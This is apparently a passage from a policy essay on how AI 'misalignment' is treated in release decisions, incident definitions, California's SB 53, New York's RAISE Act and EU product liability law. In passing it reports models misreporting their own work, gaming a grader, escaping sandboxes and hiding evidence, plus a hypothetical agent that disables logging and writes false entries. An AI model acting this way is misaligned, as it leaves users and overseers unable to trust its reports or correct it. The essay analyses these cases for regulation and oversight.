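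OpenAI would probably have held back a model with a serious ordinary defect too. Software companies often delay a release over a bug that destroys data or exposes passwords. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 while it still had an unwanted habit of mentioning goblins. The goblins and the false reports are both misalignment in the behavioural sense, so that label can't explain why OpenAI treated them differently. Much of the difference is in how much harm they could do.

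A bug in code usually delays a release until somebody corrects it, but OpenAI dropped this version and turned to future models. One likely reason is that a trained model has no single line of code to correct. The same is true of a capability failure, so this doesn't set misalignment apart.

A warning is much less useful when a model misdescribes its own work than when it is bad at a particular task. If a model is bad at converting currencies, OpenAI can publish the weakness and users can check the conversions. But users normally rely on a model's account of its work to decide what to check, so if that account is unreliable, they would have to check everything. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) makes a similar point, that the user of an agent needs to know whether its account of its actions is reliable as well as whether its answers are right.

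Calling a failure an alignment failure can also affect which procedure applies. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release. But OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra based on a comparison of its behaviour with its predecessor's, and none of the reasons the company gave concerned the model's goals.

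Such a decision is easy to confuse with one about capability. In August, OpenAI had paused some work after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping "the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that the model was showing signs of misalignment, but skill at hacking is a capability that a perfectly aligned model could have. Restricting who may use the model would reduce the cybersecurity risk but would not make the model's reports more honest.

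### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't, the OECD calls it a hazard. Since the definition covers development and use as well as malfunction, an event counts as an incident whether the harm came from a bug, a wrong goal or a system that did exactly what its user asked.

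Whether an event is counted therefore depends on the harm and barely on the diagnosis. The OECD monitor's AI-written explanation of the Hugging Face case classes the intrusion as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but the entry lists only economic or property harm and harm to reputation. A reader who rejects the claim about infrastructure could still call the event an incident because of the damage to property. Such records can help an official estimate how much harm AI systems do, but they are much less useful to an engineer trying to prevent the next case.

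In *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (28 July 2026), METR proposed that companies log cases in which AI agents take sophisticated actions against what people intended, and investigate the most serious ones. Outside researchers would lead the investigations or closely review them. An agent's escape from a sandbox would belong in the log even if it hurt nobody, whereas the OECD would count a harmless escape as a hazard at most.

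The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed. According to The Decoder, METR also wants to know whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find the cause, the investigators would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably address it.

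This requires far more access than an inquiry into a broken sandbox would. Researchers would have to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples. METR would ideally have researchers remove parts of the data and see how the behaviour changes, which is one of the few ways to test a suspected cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

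TechFeed reports that Anthropic formally asked METR to investigate the Claude incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should be required to have before they continue a large training run. The guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents.

METR's work at OpenAI in August covered less than METR had proposed because it did not trace the agents' behaviour back to their training. According to the text reposted by beSpacific (2026), it also excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI's own investigation process. Investigations also depend on trustworthy records. In October, METR reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misalignment and had found several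 new weaknesses. METR also argued that companies should protect such tools as critical to security, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Deception in California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

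AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives four kinds of incident:

| Event | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that comes about | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
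| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None |

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if the model contributes in one of several ways, such as by evading its developer's control. The clause on deception covers only deception that occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

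Under this clause, the diagnosis can decide whether a developer has to report anything. Suppose a developer's monitoring stops recording half of an agent's commands. If a mistake in the logging code caused this, the law doesn't require a report unless serious harm follows. If the agent turned off the recording and wrote false entries to cover the gap, the developer may have to report it within 15 days. The same commands go unrecorded in both cases, but the developer has an obvious reason to prefer the bug explanation.

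The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques" either. If training happened to reward an agent for skipping the log because this saved time, a lawyer could argue that the agent deceived nobody. Settling this might require the kind of investigation that METR thinks could take months. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and can amend the report later, but a company that is still investigating may claim that it hasn't yet discovered one.

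The clause also covers only deception of the *developer* to get round its controls. GPT-6.1 Astra misled users about its work, so a fault serious enough to stop a release might never have to be reported to the state. In the Hugging Face case, the agents mostly tried to deceive an automated grader, and it is debatable whether a grader is one of OpenAI's "controls".

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also raises questions about motive. It includes unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder and theft normally require a guilty state of mind, and the law contains no method for finding the equivalent in a model. A court could assume the state of mind and look only at the act, or it could try to establish what the model knew and face all the difficulties with written reasoning and confessions.

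New York's legislature used a broader test in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Under that version, a safety incident included a frontier model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This test is close to the behavioural sense of "misalignment", but it adds a severity threshold and doesn't require deception. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, though with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

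The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists misalignment with human intent among the possible sources of large-scale risk that developers following the code consider. The same list has separate entries for a tendency to invent facts, unreliable performance and harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals. But the AI Act itself defines a serious incident by its harm, much as the OECD does, and treats malfunctions the same way as other incidents.

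### Liability without goals

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm they have already suffered. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

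Suppose that Hollander's imaginary Med-AI injures a patient in Lyon. The court would apply the same test of defectiveness whether Med-AI had failed to recognise a rare disease, had learned to recommend the wrong dose because of a reversed sign in its training code, or had learned to work less carefully whenever no doctor was watching. The court may consider that a product can keep learning after its sale, but it doesn't need to determine what Med-AI was trying to do.

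Even so, the kind of failure can affect the result. A court must presume a defect if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. This rule helps a patient whose treatment plan was gibberish more than one whose plan looked reasonable because the system had falsified the notes. The directive partly offsets this by letting courts presume a defect when the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

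Unless a member state has removed this defence, manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company that typed a minus sign by accident could hardly use this defence, but one whose system behaved well in every known test while hiding what it would do elsewhere would have a better argument. A rule that ignores a system's goals could therefore be most lenient towards the manufacturers of the most deceptive systems.

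The directive also leaves out many victims. Only people can claim under it, so a company like Hugging Face can't. It doesn't cover purely financial losses either, such as the online shop's overcharges.

### Whether deception needs rules of its own

Some people conclude that the law should ignore the distinction because harm is what matters. This is persuasive for compensation. The patient's injury is no worse if Med-AI had a wrong goal than if it had a bug, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid paying by blaming a bug or a rogue AI. Judges also wouldn't have to decide a question that researchers haven't settled.

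The case for basing rules on harm is much less persuasive for reporting, because the authorities would have to wait until harm occurred. Some people therefore want separate rules for deception and for resistance to correction. A company can report only the injuries it knows about, and an agent that falsifies its logs can hide them. An agent that resists correction makes the next incident harder to stop. An ordinary bug can also disable a monitor, but it won't find another way to do so after an engineer repairs the monitor.

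Such rules are weak because they seem to require proof of what a system intended. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by naming specific acts instead, such as falsifying a log, switching off a monitor, or continuing after an order to stop. They would still need a severity threshold, because coding agents misreport their work so often that an office receiving every case would learn little.

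Such a rule would also cover some bugs, including the mistake in the logging code. That seems a minor drawback, because the developer in that case couldn't see what its agent was doing, which is worth knowing whatever the cause. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of near misses before anyone has established what went wrong. The developer would still need a diagnosis to choose the right repair, but it could no longer delay its report by arguing about the cause.
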